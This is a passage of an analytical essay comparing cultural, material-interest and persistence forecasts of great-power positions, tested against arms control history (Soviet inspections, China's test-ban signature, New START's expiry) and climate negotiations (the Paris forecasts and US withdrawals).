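The forecaster who says 70% scores better because the single refusal adds a large penalty to the confident forecaster's score. If China had accepted all four, the scores would have been 0.01 for the confident forecaster and 0.09 for the cautious one. Changing one outcome out of four reverses their ranking, so a small difference in Brier scores over a handful of negotiations means very little.

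None of the three distinguished between the proposals. A forecaster who gave 90% to the three proposals that China accepted and 30% to the one it refused would score 0.03. A theory of state behaviour ought to provide that kind of improvement. But the persistence forecast can be hard to improve on. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance each time to the United States repeating its previous vote on the Cuban embargo would have scored about 0.06 over the 31 forecasts.

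Scholars who explain state positions by culture or by interest have rarely attached probabilities to their claims. For past negotiations, we can therefore usually check only which theory predicted the right direction. If we now turned "China guards its sovereignty" into a probability of 80%, the resulting score would be falsely precise.

### What each theory predicts

The predictions below combine the cultural accounts of the three powers with the main material models.

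| Proposal | Culture | Interest | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | China refuses foreign inspectors even on equal terms. Russia accepts them only with the same rights as the United States. | A state refuses if inspectors would expose a weakness, and may accept a method that reveals only whether it complies. | Each state repeats its last answer to a comparable inspection. |
| Binding limits | The United States resists a treaty even where it has no lead to protect. Russia refuses a text that others wrote. China insists on equality. | The leader resists a common cap and those behind it favour one. Any state may accept a limit that costs it little. | States that stayed out of the last comparable treaty stay out of the next. |
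| Hotlines | All three accept, though China decides for itself what to report. | All three accept, because a hotline costs little and exposes little. | States that have agreed to one before agree again. |
| Statements of principle | All three accept if the wording respects their rank and sovereignty. | All three accept, because signing costs almost nothing. | States that signed the last one sign the next. |

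Hotlines and statements of principle are mostly what Desch calls indistinguishable cases, where the competing explanations predict the same outcome. There could still be some support for the cultural accounts if a state rejected a text that placed no burden on it because of a phrase about its rank, as long as someone had identified that phrase beforehand.

Inspections allow a better test, because a proposal can change who inspects without changing what they see, or the reverse. The first change should matter to China if its position comes from the memory of the unequal treaties, and the second if it comes from interest. Real proposals seldom separate the two, since the inspectors whom China fears as foreigners are usually also the ones who would see too much.

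The table has a serious defect because it was drawn up in 2026, when the outcomes of most of the negotiations were already known. Anyone making such a table now can easily choose the version of a theory that fits without meaning to. Some of the theories were also developed from the cases that would be used to test them. Coe and Vaynman already knew the history of arms control when they developed their argument about inspections, so its fit with that history is weaker evidence than a fit with something new. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta based their theory on earlier pollution problems, so the later climate talks are a fairer test of it. The AI record is fairer still, because all these theories existed before governments began to negotiate about advanced AI in 2023, even if nobody had yet written down what each implied for those negotiations.

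## Evidence from arms control

At least three times since the Second World War, a great power has taken a position on arms control that contradicted one of the main theories. In 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to the kind of inspections it had refused for forty years. In 1996 China agreed to give up nuclear testing, although its rivals had far more test data. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the same test ban, which would have preserved an American lead. These decisions are useful tests because the theories disagree about them, but selecting surprising decisions makes the persistence forecast look worse than it is. Including China's refusal of three-way nuclear talks since 2019 helps to correct this bias, because that case has so far produced no surprises.

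### Forty years of Soviet refusals

The Baruch Plan would have sent international inspectors into the Soviet Union and given no state a veto over the punishment of violators. In June 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the plan's order, so that states would ban the bomb and destroy existing ones, all of them American, before settling the question of control. At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower made a simpler offer, known as Open Skies, under which each country would hand over plans of its military installations and let the other photograph them from the air. The Soviet party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told him it was a scheme for spying.

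A culture of secrecy older than the Soviet state would explain both refusals, but Soviet strategic interests would too. Soviet agents could buy maps and aerial photographs of much of the United States, while American planners didn't know where many Soviet targets were, so an equal exchange would have helped the United States far more. Secrecy also protected Khrushchev's bluff about the size of his missile force. He boasted in the late 1950s that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but in 1961 American analysts found only a handful of intercontinental missiles in satellite photographs of the launch sites. Because both theories predict the refusals, this evidence doesn't favor either one.

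A forecaster who expected Russian secrecy to rule out any foreign inspection would have been wrong several times before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. In May 1955, Soviet leaders proposed placing foreign observers at ports, railway junctions and airfields to warn of preparations for a surprise attack. In the test-ban talks of 1962, they offered two or three inspections a year, but the Americans would not go below seven. The two sides settled in 1963 for a treaty that left underground tests legal and needed no inspectors.

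### Stockholm and the INF Treaty

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 and said that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection. He soon had a chance to act on this in Stockholm, where 35 states from Europe and North America had been discussing since 1984 how to make a surprise attack less likely. Soviet delegates there had treated inspection as espionage. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the delegation, later recalled that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, argued in Moscow against accepting inspection, and that Gorbachev then sent him to Stockholm to announce the change himself.

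Under the September 1986 agreement, any participant that suspected an undeclared exercise could demand to see it. The host had to admit inspectors within 36 hours, but didn't have to accept more than three inspections a year. American officers carried out the first inspection on Soviet territory in August 1987, near Minsk.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and President Reagan signed that December, went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched their destruction and could return at short notice for 13 years. Each country also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and the Russians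 at Magna, Utah.

### "Anywhere, anytime"

The American draft of the INF Treaty in March 1987 included a right to inspect suspicious sites "anywhere, anytime". Officials in Washington had to reconsider once Moscow seemed willing to agree and asked for the same right at private American factories and at bases in Western Europe. Intelligence agencies worried about exposing secret programmes that had nothing to do with missiles, companies worried about trade secrets, and lawyers pointed to the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. In August 1987 the administration withdrew the demand, and the treaty restricted inspectors to listed sites.

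Washington could also ask for less verification by then. Until July, each side had planned to keep 100 warheads on such missiles, and inspectors would have had to check that neither side exceeded that limit. Under a complete ban, a single missile anywhere was a violation, and neither army could test or train with a hidden force without some risk of detection by satellite.

In the negotiations on chemical weapons, the United States also proposed strict inspections and then sought to limit them after the Soviet Union had accepted. Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in 1984 with compulsory inspections at short notice. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted compulsory inspection in August 1987. In 1991 the United States proposed letting the host country limit what inspectors saw, and the 1993 convention allows this.

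Coe and Vaynman's model explains the American retreat better than any tradition of openness does, because even an open society can safely allow only so much access. Critics at the time suspected that some officials had demanded so much only because they counted on a Soviet refusal. Whether or not the critics were right, a forecaster can infer little about what a state will sign from its demand for inspections until its rival looks likely to agree.

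### New thinking or economic strain

The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1970s, the armed forces consumed perhaps 15 percent of output or more, and the price of oil, the country's main export, roughly halved in 1986. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that this decline was the main reason Soviet leaders retreated, and that even conservatives in the army and the party saw no good alternative. Robert English, a historian of Soviet thought, replies that Gorbachev's predecessors had faced much the same decline and responded by demanding more discipline. In his account, Gorbachev and his advisers drew on the "new thinking", a set of ideas about shared security that Soviet intellectuals had been developing since the 1960s.

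The two explanations can be reconciled. Economic strain gave Soviet leaders a reason to want agreements. Admitting foreign officers to Minsk saved Moscow no money, but Reagan required inspections as a condition of an agreement. Whether Soviet leaders would accept them depended on how much they valued secrecy, and Gorbachev's circle valued it less than their predecessors had. Coe and Vaynman recount that they suspected the generals were mostly hiding waste. The reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, which officials at first tried to conceal, gave them another reason to distrust secrecy.

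Under the test rules, the account of Russia as a secretive country failed, and so did the persistence forecast. The interest models predicted the general direction, but no one could have used Soviet growth rates in 1984 to predict that inspectors would reach Minsk in 1987. The theory of competing subcultures did best because it predicts reversals when a new group takes charge, and the Soviet reversal came within eighteen months of Gorbachev's appointment. But to predict it in March 1985, an analyst would have needed to know Gorbachev's views, and few people in the West did.

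### China gives up nuclear testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (quoted in Matsick, 2020, *Shaking the Rust Off the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Ratification Process*). By then China had carried out 45 tests, according to Gill and Medeiros in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. The United States had carried out 1,030, according to Gallagher (2019) in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, which also lists 715 for the Soviet Union and Russia and 210 for France.

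A test ban limits each country to what it has already learned from testing. China had the most to lose. Its engineers wanted smaller warheads for mobile missiles, which would be harder to destroy than missiles in silos, and safety devices to prevent accidental explosions. A laboratory with few test results finds it harder to change a design and still be confident that it will work. The Chinese laboratories also had weaker computers for simulating explosions. Structural realism predicts that a state in this position will refuse a ban or stall until it finishes its tests.

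Johnston's January 1996 article *Learning versus Adaptation* asked why China had become more cooperative in arms control. Chinese officials might have learned, coming to believe that rivals could make each other safer, or they might have adapted, pursuing the same power as before with more tactful diplomacy. Gallagher recounts that Johnston found a group of Chinese specialists with foreign contacts, much like the specialists who had influenced Gorbachev, but still expected China to adapt rather than learn. Using evidence up to the autumn of 1995, Johnston predicted that China would cooperate enough to look good, but would not commit itself to a ban in 1996 if the ban limited the development of a more flexible nuclear force.

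Few forecasts in this field satisfy the first test rule as well as this one, which has a date and a stated reason and was published before the event. China signed that September. In the last year of talks it had dropped its demands that the treaty allow "peaceful" nuclear explosions and that the nuclear powers promise not to use the bomb first against one another. It also stopped testing immediately, though it could have reserved the right to continue until the treaty took effect.

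### Why Johnston's forecast failed

One explanation is that China didn't want to be isolated. After France's last nuclear test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended its grant aid in protest, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, had complained officially. Gill and Medeiros describe a dispute in Beijing between the weapons laboratories and the army, which said China was "not technically ready", and the Foreign Ministry, which said China's reputation as a responsible power was at stake. The leadership sided with the ministry. Johnston's own later book attributes Chinese concessions in arms control forums partly to social influence.

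Another possible explanation is that China had already got most of what it needed from testing. It carried out six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice its usual rate, and made its main concessions only after announcing that a single test remained. Its warhead technology may also have been more advanced than foreigners thought. A US congressional committee alleged in 1999 that China had stolen the design of America's most advanced warhead. Beijing denied the theft, but its denial revealed that it had learned to miniaturise warheads by the 1980s. Gill and Medeiros point out that information from either espionage or China's own research could have made the leadership more willing to sign.

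This would make Johnston's reasoning defensible, because he predicted a refusal only if the ban limited the weapons China wanted. But experts from the Chinese weapons laboratory and the army said that the ban hurt China more than the other nuclear powers, particularly in designing warheads small enough for several to fit on one missile. China has since deployed missiles with multiple warheads, which suggests that the experts overestimated the damage. In 1995, nobody outside the Chinese government could have judged whether the ban would limit the weapons China wanted, so a forecaster would have had to predict signing or refusal without knowing.

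Gallagher offers a third explanation, based on Chinese leaders' belief that a small nuclear force able to retaliate was enough. In 1982 China had offered to stop testing and producing weapons, and to join later talks on reductions, if the superpowers halved their arsenals and stopped testing too. By 1996 Washington and Moscow had made large cuts, and they seemed to Beijing to be coming round to its view. Gallagher calls the choice between interest and strategic culture "a false dichotomy", since a government pursues its interests as it understands them. Gallagher may well be right, but a forecaster still has to know which understanding of those interests will prevail, and Gallagher's account came more than twenty years after the decision.

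The cultural account predicts that China will refuse foreign inspectors even on equal terms, but China accepted on-site inspections in the test ban treaty. It fought over who could order one, because it feared that powerful countries would use the right for espionage, and the final text requires 30 votes in a council of 51 states. China also wanted the treaty's monitoring system to include satellites. A government that valued secrecy for its own sake would be unlikely to ask for that, but the request makes sense for one that resented America's having the only good satellite images. The treaty's inspections have never begun because it is not yet in force, but China also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit Chinese chemical plants.

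The strict cultural forecast, that China would reject inspectors, was wrong about the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996. A looser forecast, that China would insist on equality, did better. Structural realism failed unless one accepts the defence that China signed because it had finished modernising its arsenal. A forecast based on China's past behaviour would have been right only if it relied on recent precedents, since China had refused the partial test ban of 1963 but joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Social pressure from near-total isolation best explains the timing, but Johnston developed that theory after 1996, partly from this case.

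The US government has accused China of breaking its promise by testing in 2020. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* notes that the line between no nuclear yield and a very low one is blurred enough for states to call some activities experiments rather than tests.

### China and the three-way talks

In 2019 the first Trump administration began to insist that China join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons, but China refused. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the American envoy put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and published a photograph. The next month Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said that China would gladly join if the United States cut its arsenal to the size of China's.

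China's official position is still that the two largest powers should cut their arsenals first because its own is much smaller, a point its 2025 white paper repeats. But the size of the cuts it requires has changed. Its 1982 offer required a reduction by half. By 1988, Gill and Medeiros note, China was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" reductions. American and Russian stockpiles have since fallen by more than 80 percent from their 1980s peak, and China still has not joined.

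China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2015. Breaking Defense (2025) reports an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that China added about 100 warheads in a single year, passing 600 in 2025, and had finished or nearly finished around 350 silos for intercontinental missiles. *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) gives SIPRI's estimate for 2026 as 620 warheads. That is still only about a sixth of the American stockpile, so Beijing will be able to argue from the smaller size of its arsenal for a long time.

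Structural realism does not easily explain this refusal. If all three powers had accepted the ceiling in New START, the last US–Russian treaty, it would have constrained the United States and Russia while leaving China, which has very few deployed warheads, room to deploy more. A weaker state should welcome such a ceiling, or at least want to discuss it. China may have expected Washington to demand a freeze instead. Or it may have objected to verification, as Coe and Vaynman's model would suggest, because inspectors who count warheads also learn where they are. Wu's argument that China became habitually secretive when it was weak leads to the same prediction, as does the cultural account.

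The refusal is therefore an indistinguishable case in Desch's sense. The persistence forecast has been right every year since 2019 and is simpler than all the theories.

China's conduct in smaller talks is more informative. It held a round of arms control consultations with American officials in November 2023, then suspended the talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan. It also broke off military contacts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade. Gallagher explains that Americans expect technical cooperation to build trust, while Chinese officials think trust in each other's intentions must come first. This implies that Beijing will give up even useful risk-reduction talks after a political quarrel. That specific prediction has mostly held, but the American government also cut off military contacts after the Tiananmen killings in 1989, so the habit is not unique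 to China.

### Three American decisions

American exceptionalism predicts that the United States will resist binding treaties even where it has no lead to protect. In its three best-known arms control decisions around 2000, the country refused twice and accepted once.

| Agreement | What the United States could gain | What foreigners could inspect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | A freeze on a large lead in test data | Places where instruments had detected a possible explosion | Senate rejected it, 48 to 51, in October 1999 |
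| Biological weapons protocol | Declarations from foreign laboratories and visits to them | Biodefence laboratories, drug and biotechnology companies | Bush administration rejected it in July 2001 |
| New START | Limits on the only comparable arsenal | Missile, submarine and bomber bases | Senate approved it, 71 to 26, in December 2010 |

The test ban is the hardest of these cases for structural realism to explain, because the US Senate rejected a treaty that would have helped preserve the American nuclear lead. Opponents also appealed to national interest. Jon Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona, argued that nobody could verify the treaty, that American warheads might become unreliable without tests, and that the ban would do little to stop other countries from getting the bomb. A model based on national interest that includes both the American lead and the ageing warheads is consistent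 with either vote, so it can't predict the result unless it specifies how much weight each factor gets.

The biological weapons protocol would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected violations to the 1972 convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors. The American delegation told the other negotiators in Geneva that the protocol would not catch cheats, would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk, and could not be fixed by redrafting. Soon afterwards the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, one of which had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The transparency–security trade-off explains this refusal well, since the United States had more laboratories to expose than any other country, and exceptionalism also predicts it.

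New START contradicts the cultural forecast. This binding treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and 13 Republican senators voted for it. The Senate had earlier approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988 and the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in 1997, even though that convention allows foreign inspectors into private American chemical plants.

A cultural tradition of detailed verification only partly explains the American record. It could explain why Americans ratified the treaty they could check and rejected the two they couldn't, and Gallagher describes American policy in roughly these terms. But the treaty on strategic weapons that George W. Bush signed with Putin in 2002 contained no verification measures of its own, and the Senate approved it by 95 votes to none. Rejecting the biological protocol also left the 1972 convention with no verification at all,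 which a preference for verification doesn't easily explain.

The approved agreements all had the support of the people who could have blocked them. American chemical companies helped to write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied for it, whereas drug companies objected to routine visits under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. President Obama won Republican votes for New START by promising to modernise the nuclear arsenal. In 1999 only four of 55 Republican senators voted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Two days before the vote, President Clinton had asked the Senate to postpone it because he knew the treaty lacked support.

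A single national culture can't explain these decisions unless it is defined so loosely that it could also have explained the opposite ones. Putnam's two-level game explains them better. For the test ban, it also meets the first rule, because a forecaster could have counted the votes before the Senate voted. It helps less with the biological protocol, which never reached the Senate. To predict that decision, a forecaster needed to know what the new administration thought of multilateral inspections, and its officials had been open about their doubts.

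### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western sanctions and visa rules prevented its inspectors from travelling to the United States as freely as Americans could travel to Russia. This matches the strategic-culture prediction that Russia will accept inspectors only if it has the same rights as the United States. But Russia was six months into its invasion of Ukraine and had new reasons to keep Americans away from its bomber bases, so the complaint about unequal access may have been a pretext. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, while promising to keep to its numerical limits.

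New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its text allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021, so keeping the limits would have required a new understanding. Putin had offered one, but according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned it down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

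The six months ended without an agreement. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the American wish for a better deal as the enemy of a good one. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

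Structural realism explains both positions fairly easily. American planners had accepted the treaty's limits when they had one large nuclear rival, and China is becoming a second. Russia has an expensive war and a much smaller economy, so it gains from a ceiling that the United States could afford to exceed. The cultural account also predicts that Russia would value a treaty that makes it America's equal. A forecast that American policy would stay the same would have failed, because Washington had either extended or replaced its limits on strategic weapons for most of the previous fifty years, and this time it did neither.

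On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) says the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. The three countries had already signed a statement containing the same sentence in January 2022, together with Britain and France, and all five have discussed nuclear matters in a regular forum since 2010. Signing such a declaration requires almost no sacrifice, so every theory predicts that the three would sign.

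Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants the five powers to freeze the size of their nuclear forces as a first step. China would probably refuse, since a freeze would fix its arsenal at about a sixth of America's. Realism, the habit of secrecy and the persistence forecast all predict that refusal, so it would not help to distinguish between them. A common ceiling well above China's present numbers, initially without inspectors, would be a better test. Structural realism predicts that China would at least discuss this offer. If China still refused, neither its relative weakness nor a fear of inspectors would be enough to explain why.

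## Evidence from climate negotiations

In October and November 2015, a team of researchers published forecasts of what governments would agree to at the Paris climate conference that December. Scholars who study treaties rarely make such forecasts and usually explain outcomes afterward. Climate negotiations also provide long records of two great powers changing their positions. China resisted outside checks on its emissions in 2009 but accepted them in 2015. The United States has since joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice.

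### The Paris forecasts

*Predicting Paris* (Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2016) divided the negotiations into 13 issues, such as how much money governments would promise to raise and how strictly each country's emissions would be reviewed, and gave each issue a scale from 0 to 100. On the review scale, 0 meant "international consultation and analysis", the light review that developing countries already faced, and 100 meant the compliance system of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding targets for industrialised countries.

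In September 2015 the team asked 104 people who followed the talks to forecast each outcome, and 38 did. A third of them were researchers and a quarter were negotiators. Most came from Western countries.

The team also ran two computer models. For both, they estimated the positions of 16 countries and blocs from interviews and 185 documents, along with each one's influence and its concern about each issue. The Exchange Model starts from the average position, weighted by influence and concern, and then simulates trades. For example, a bloc that cares more about money than about review can give way on review in return for support on money. One version allowed trades across all 13 issues, and another only between related ones. The Predictioneer's Game, the successor to Bueno de Mesquita's original bargaining model, treats each issue separately. States make offers or apply pressure without knowing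 whether the other side will retaliate or give in.

To score the forecasts, the team needed to establish what the governments had agreed, so it asked 12 outside experts to place the final text on the scales. Six replied, and their answers differed by more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues. One negotiator told the team that diplomats spent much of their next meeting, in Bonn, working out what they had decided in Paris. The team then coded the text itself and therefore scored its own forecasts. It had also revised some of the models' inputs since publication, though the forecasts changed only slightly.

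| Forecast | Average error in points | Issues within 10 points | Issues off by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, pooled | 14.9 | 6 | 1 |
| Experts, individually | 20.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange Model, trades across all issues | 24.4 | 0 | 3 |
| Exchange Model, trades between related issues | 18.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Answering 50 every time | 18.8 | 4 | 1 |

The last row is a simple benchmark, based on the team's coding of the text: answering 50 to every question, which requires no knowledge of climate politics. The better models did only about as well as this, a poor result for a method whose inventor reports an accuracy of about 90 percent. The pooled experts did better than any of the models, but over 13 issues the difference is not statistically significant.

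The pooled forecast was significantly more accurate than individual experts, beating their average performance on all 13 issues. Arithmetic explains much of this, because the mean forecast can never miss by more than the experts do on average. Suppose two experts forecast 30 and 70 and the outcome is 45. They miss by 20 on average, but the mean of their forecasts is 50, which misses by only 5. If they had forecast 20 and 40 for an outcome of 60, both would have been too low, and pooling would have gained nothing. The size of the gain, about six points, is more informative because it shows that the experts' errors often lay on both sides of the outcome.

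The experts and the models were all too pessimistic about review, the issue closest to verifying an AI agreement. The pooled experts forecast 43 and the models between 44 and 58, while the team coded the outcome as 70. Pashley reported before the conference that the models left out "political momentum", which might explain this error. But momentum alone would not explain why the models also greatly overestimated how much money governments would promise and how strong the emissions goal for 2050 would be.

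The study can't be used to determine whether culture or interest explains a state's position, because positions were among the inputs and the team forecast the collective result. It included no cultural model to compare with the others, and no forecast that simply assumed the status quo would persist. On the issue of review, such a forecast would have predicted the existing light system, a score of 0, and missed by 70 points.

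### Where the positions came from

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta try to predict a country's position from its vulnerability and its costs. Their model did better on the ozone layer than on acid rain, and they note that states' interests were closer on ozone than they are on climate. The United States has tended to resist climate limits because of high costs and scientific uncertainty, while small island states, threatened by rising seas, broke with other developing countries to demand action.

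Bailer and Weiler (2014), in *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations*, tested such explanations on more than 100 countries. They coded 1,600 pages of proposals from the two years before the Copenhagen summit of December 2009, then checked the results against interviews with delegates from 56 countries. They looked at countries' positions on how far industrialised countries together should cut emissions by 2020 and how much those countries should pay to help poorer countries cut theirs.

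Bailer and Weiler then measured how far each country stood from the median position. On emission cuts, industrialised countries stood about nine points from the median and developing countries about three, other things being equal. On money, industrialised countries stood about five points away and developing countries about 13. Bailer and Weiler think rich countries were offering money to make up for their reluctance to cut emissions. Larger economies took more extreme positions on both issues. Vulnerable countries and democracies were closer to the median on money, but neither vulnerability nor democracy made a significant difference on emission cuts.

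Two plausible influences, the share of fossil fuels in a country's economy and its membership of international organisations, made no significant difference to either issue. The second result is only weak evidence against Johnston's theory that officials learn cooperation from contact with foreign diplomats, because a count of memberships is a poor measure of which officials met whom.

This research gives material explanations only modest support. Distance from the median shows how unusual a country's position was, but not whether it wanted larger or smaller cuts. Russia proposed the smallest cut, 25 percent, and Bolivia the largest, 49 percent, yet both count as far from the middle. Bailer and Weiler also did not include a cultural variable. The division between industrialised and developing countries, which mattered most for emission cuts, reflects wealth, but governments also wrote it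 into the 1992 climate convention as a judgment about who had caused the problem. A statistical model can't separate a poor country's interest in avoiding costs from its belief that others should pay.

Russia's most important climate decision, to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, is easier to explain. Under the protocol, Russia promised to keep its emissions at the level of 1990. Its industry had since collapsed and emissions had fallen by about a third, so the promise did not require any cuts. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not take effect unless Russia ratified it. Russia did so in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Russian leaders may also have enjoyed being indispensable, but they received a concrete benefit for ratifying, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's model allows for side payments of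 this kind.

### China from Copenhagen to Paris

Before the Copenhagen summit, China promised to cut its carbon emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020. Because its economy was growing fast, total emissions could still rise. At the summit, China rejected any targets for 2050, even for industrialised countries, and would not support a call for a binding treaty within a year. According to Brookings' *Climate Change and China's Global Responsibilities*, China also refused until the last minute to accept wording that might lead to international verification.

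Lee recounts in *China Fears Climate Change Openness* that the Obama administration had pressed China on this point. It offered to contribute to a $100 billion fund for poor countries, but only if all major economies accepted "transparent verification". Lee calls this a trap, since everyone knew the condition was aimed at Beijing. The summit's final accord provided only for "international consultations and analysis" that respected national sovereignty.

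A cultural account explains this conduct easily. A government that remembers the unequal treaties will object to foreign checks, especially when the countries that industrialised first demand them. Chinese officials argued that those countries bore the main responsibility for cutting emissions. But China's interests also gave it reason to object. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *A danger or an opportunity?* found that Beijing would not sacrifice growth for international commitments. Even a target for rich countries alone could hurt China, because once governments agree on a safe global total for emissions, setting the rich countries' share also determines how much is left for everyone else.

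By 2015 China's position had changed, although its history had not. Conrad (2012), in *China in Copenhagen*, noticed that China's domestic climate policy was already changing quickly in 2009 while its negotiators held to their old position. He concluded that the country's interests had changed and its leaders were hesitating to adjust its position. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) added that the Chinese government had become more comfortable with slower growth and more worried about environmental damage at home. Smog over Beijing in January 2013 had angered the public, and burning less coal would reduce both smog and carbon emissions. Chinese companies had also become the world's largest makers of solar panels, so they stood to profit from other countries' climate policies.

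China then reached an agreement with Washington, and in November 2014 Xi and Obama announced their national targets together. China promised that its carbon emissions would peak around 2030. The following September, Sprinz and colleagues note, the two presidents declared their personal commitment to an agreement in Paris. The arrangement gave China equal standing with the United States and helped Obama answer American critics who said that China was doing nothing, so both governments had practical reasons to want it.

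Air pollution and the solar industry explain the change in China's position better than sovereignty and historical responsibility do, because Chinese officials invoked both principles before and after it. Strategic culture is more useful for explaining the terms of the Paris Agreement, which lets each government choose its own target and requires reviews to be "non-intrusive" and "respectful of national sovereignty". But the Obama administration also needed voluntary targets, because the Senate would not have approved binding ones. On the last day in Paris, American diplomats insisted on replacing "shall" with "should" in the passage on rich countries' emission cuts. The wording on reviews is better evidence of Chinese sensitivity about sovereignty than the voluntary targets are, though other developing countries wanted that wording too.

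In September 2025, Xi announced China's latest pledge, to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. This is surprisingly little for a country that was leading a worldwide race to build renewable energy (Sadasivam, 2025). China has more clean technology to sell than anyone, which by Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's reasoning should have made it favour strict rules. But it also has coal-mining provinces to protect, and its leaders prefer targets they are sure to meet. China reached its 2030 goal for wind and solar power six years early. A persistence forecast would have correctly predicted another modest pledge.

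### Five American reversals

On 25 July 1997, five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), said that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that set new limits for industrialised countries without also setting them for developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. It names China first among the countries that would be exempt from new commitments.

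A structural realist would recognise the worry about a rival that faces no limits, and American exceptionalism also predicts resistance to a binding treaty. In Putnam's terms, the senators had announced the limits of the American win-set in advance. President Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway in 1998, but he never asked the Senate to approve it. Since then, positions have changed with almost every change of party in the White House:

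| President | Decision | Date |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | Rejected the Kyoto Protocol | March 2001 |
| Obama | Joined the Paris Agreement | September 2016 |
| Trump | Announced withdrawal, which took effect in November 2020 | June 2017 |
| Biden | Rejoined | February 2021 |
| Trump | Ordered a second withdrawal, which took effect in January 2026 | January 2025 |

In January 2026 Trump went further and ordered the country out of the 1992 climate convention itself, along with 65 other international organisations and agreements. This went against American precedent, since the United States was the first industrialised country to join, under a Republican president, George H. W. Bush. The exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the formal notice of withdrawal, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). In November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press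 for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), 18 members of the House of Representatives travelled to the UN climate conference in Turkey to press for renewed cooperation, but they could not change the country's status.

Slow-moving causes can't explain this record. If the growth of the American oil and gas industry made leaving more attractive every year, the government would eventually leave and then stay out. A cause that moves steadily in one direction can account for one of the withdrawals since 2016 but not for the return between them. National culture has the further problem that it hardly changed. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that justified the 2026 withdrawals by "U.S. sovereignty and economic strength". That phrase reflects American exceptionalism, but Obama and Biden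 joined while leading a country with the same culture.

The US position on the Paris Agreement should have been easy for both theories to predict. The agreement requires each government to submit a target and report on its progress, but lets it choose the target and imposes no penalty for missing it. Cultural accounts predict that Americans will accept voluntary commitments, and material accounts predict that states will sign agreements that demand little of them. Obama and Biden joined, as both accounts predict, but Trump withdrew. A defender of the material account could reply that Trump thought the agreement would harm the country, while Obama and Biden thought it would help. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said of the United States that the agreement was "entirely in its national interests," in UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026).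 If presidents disagree this much about the national interest, an analyst can't use it to predict the country's position without knowing who is president.

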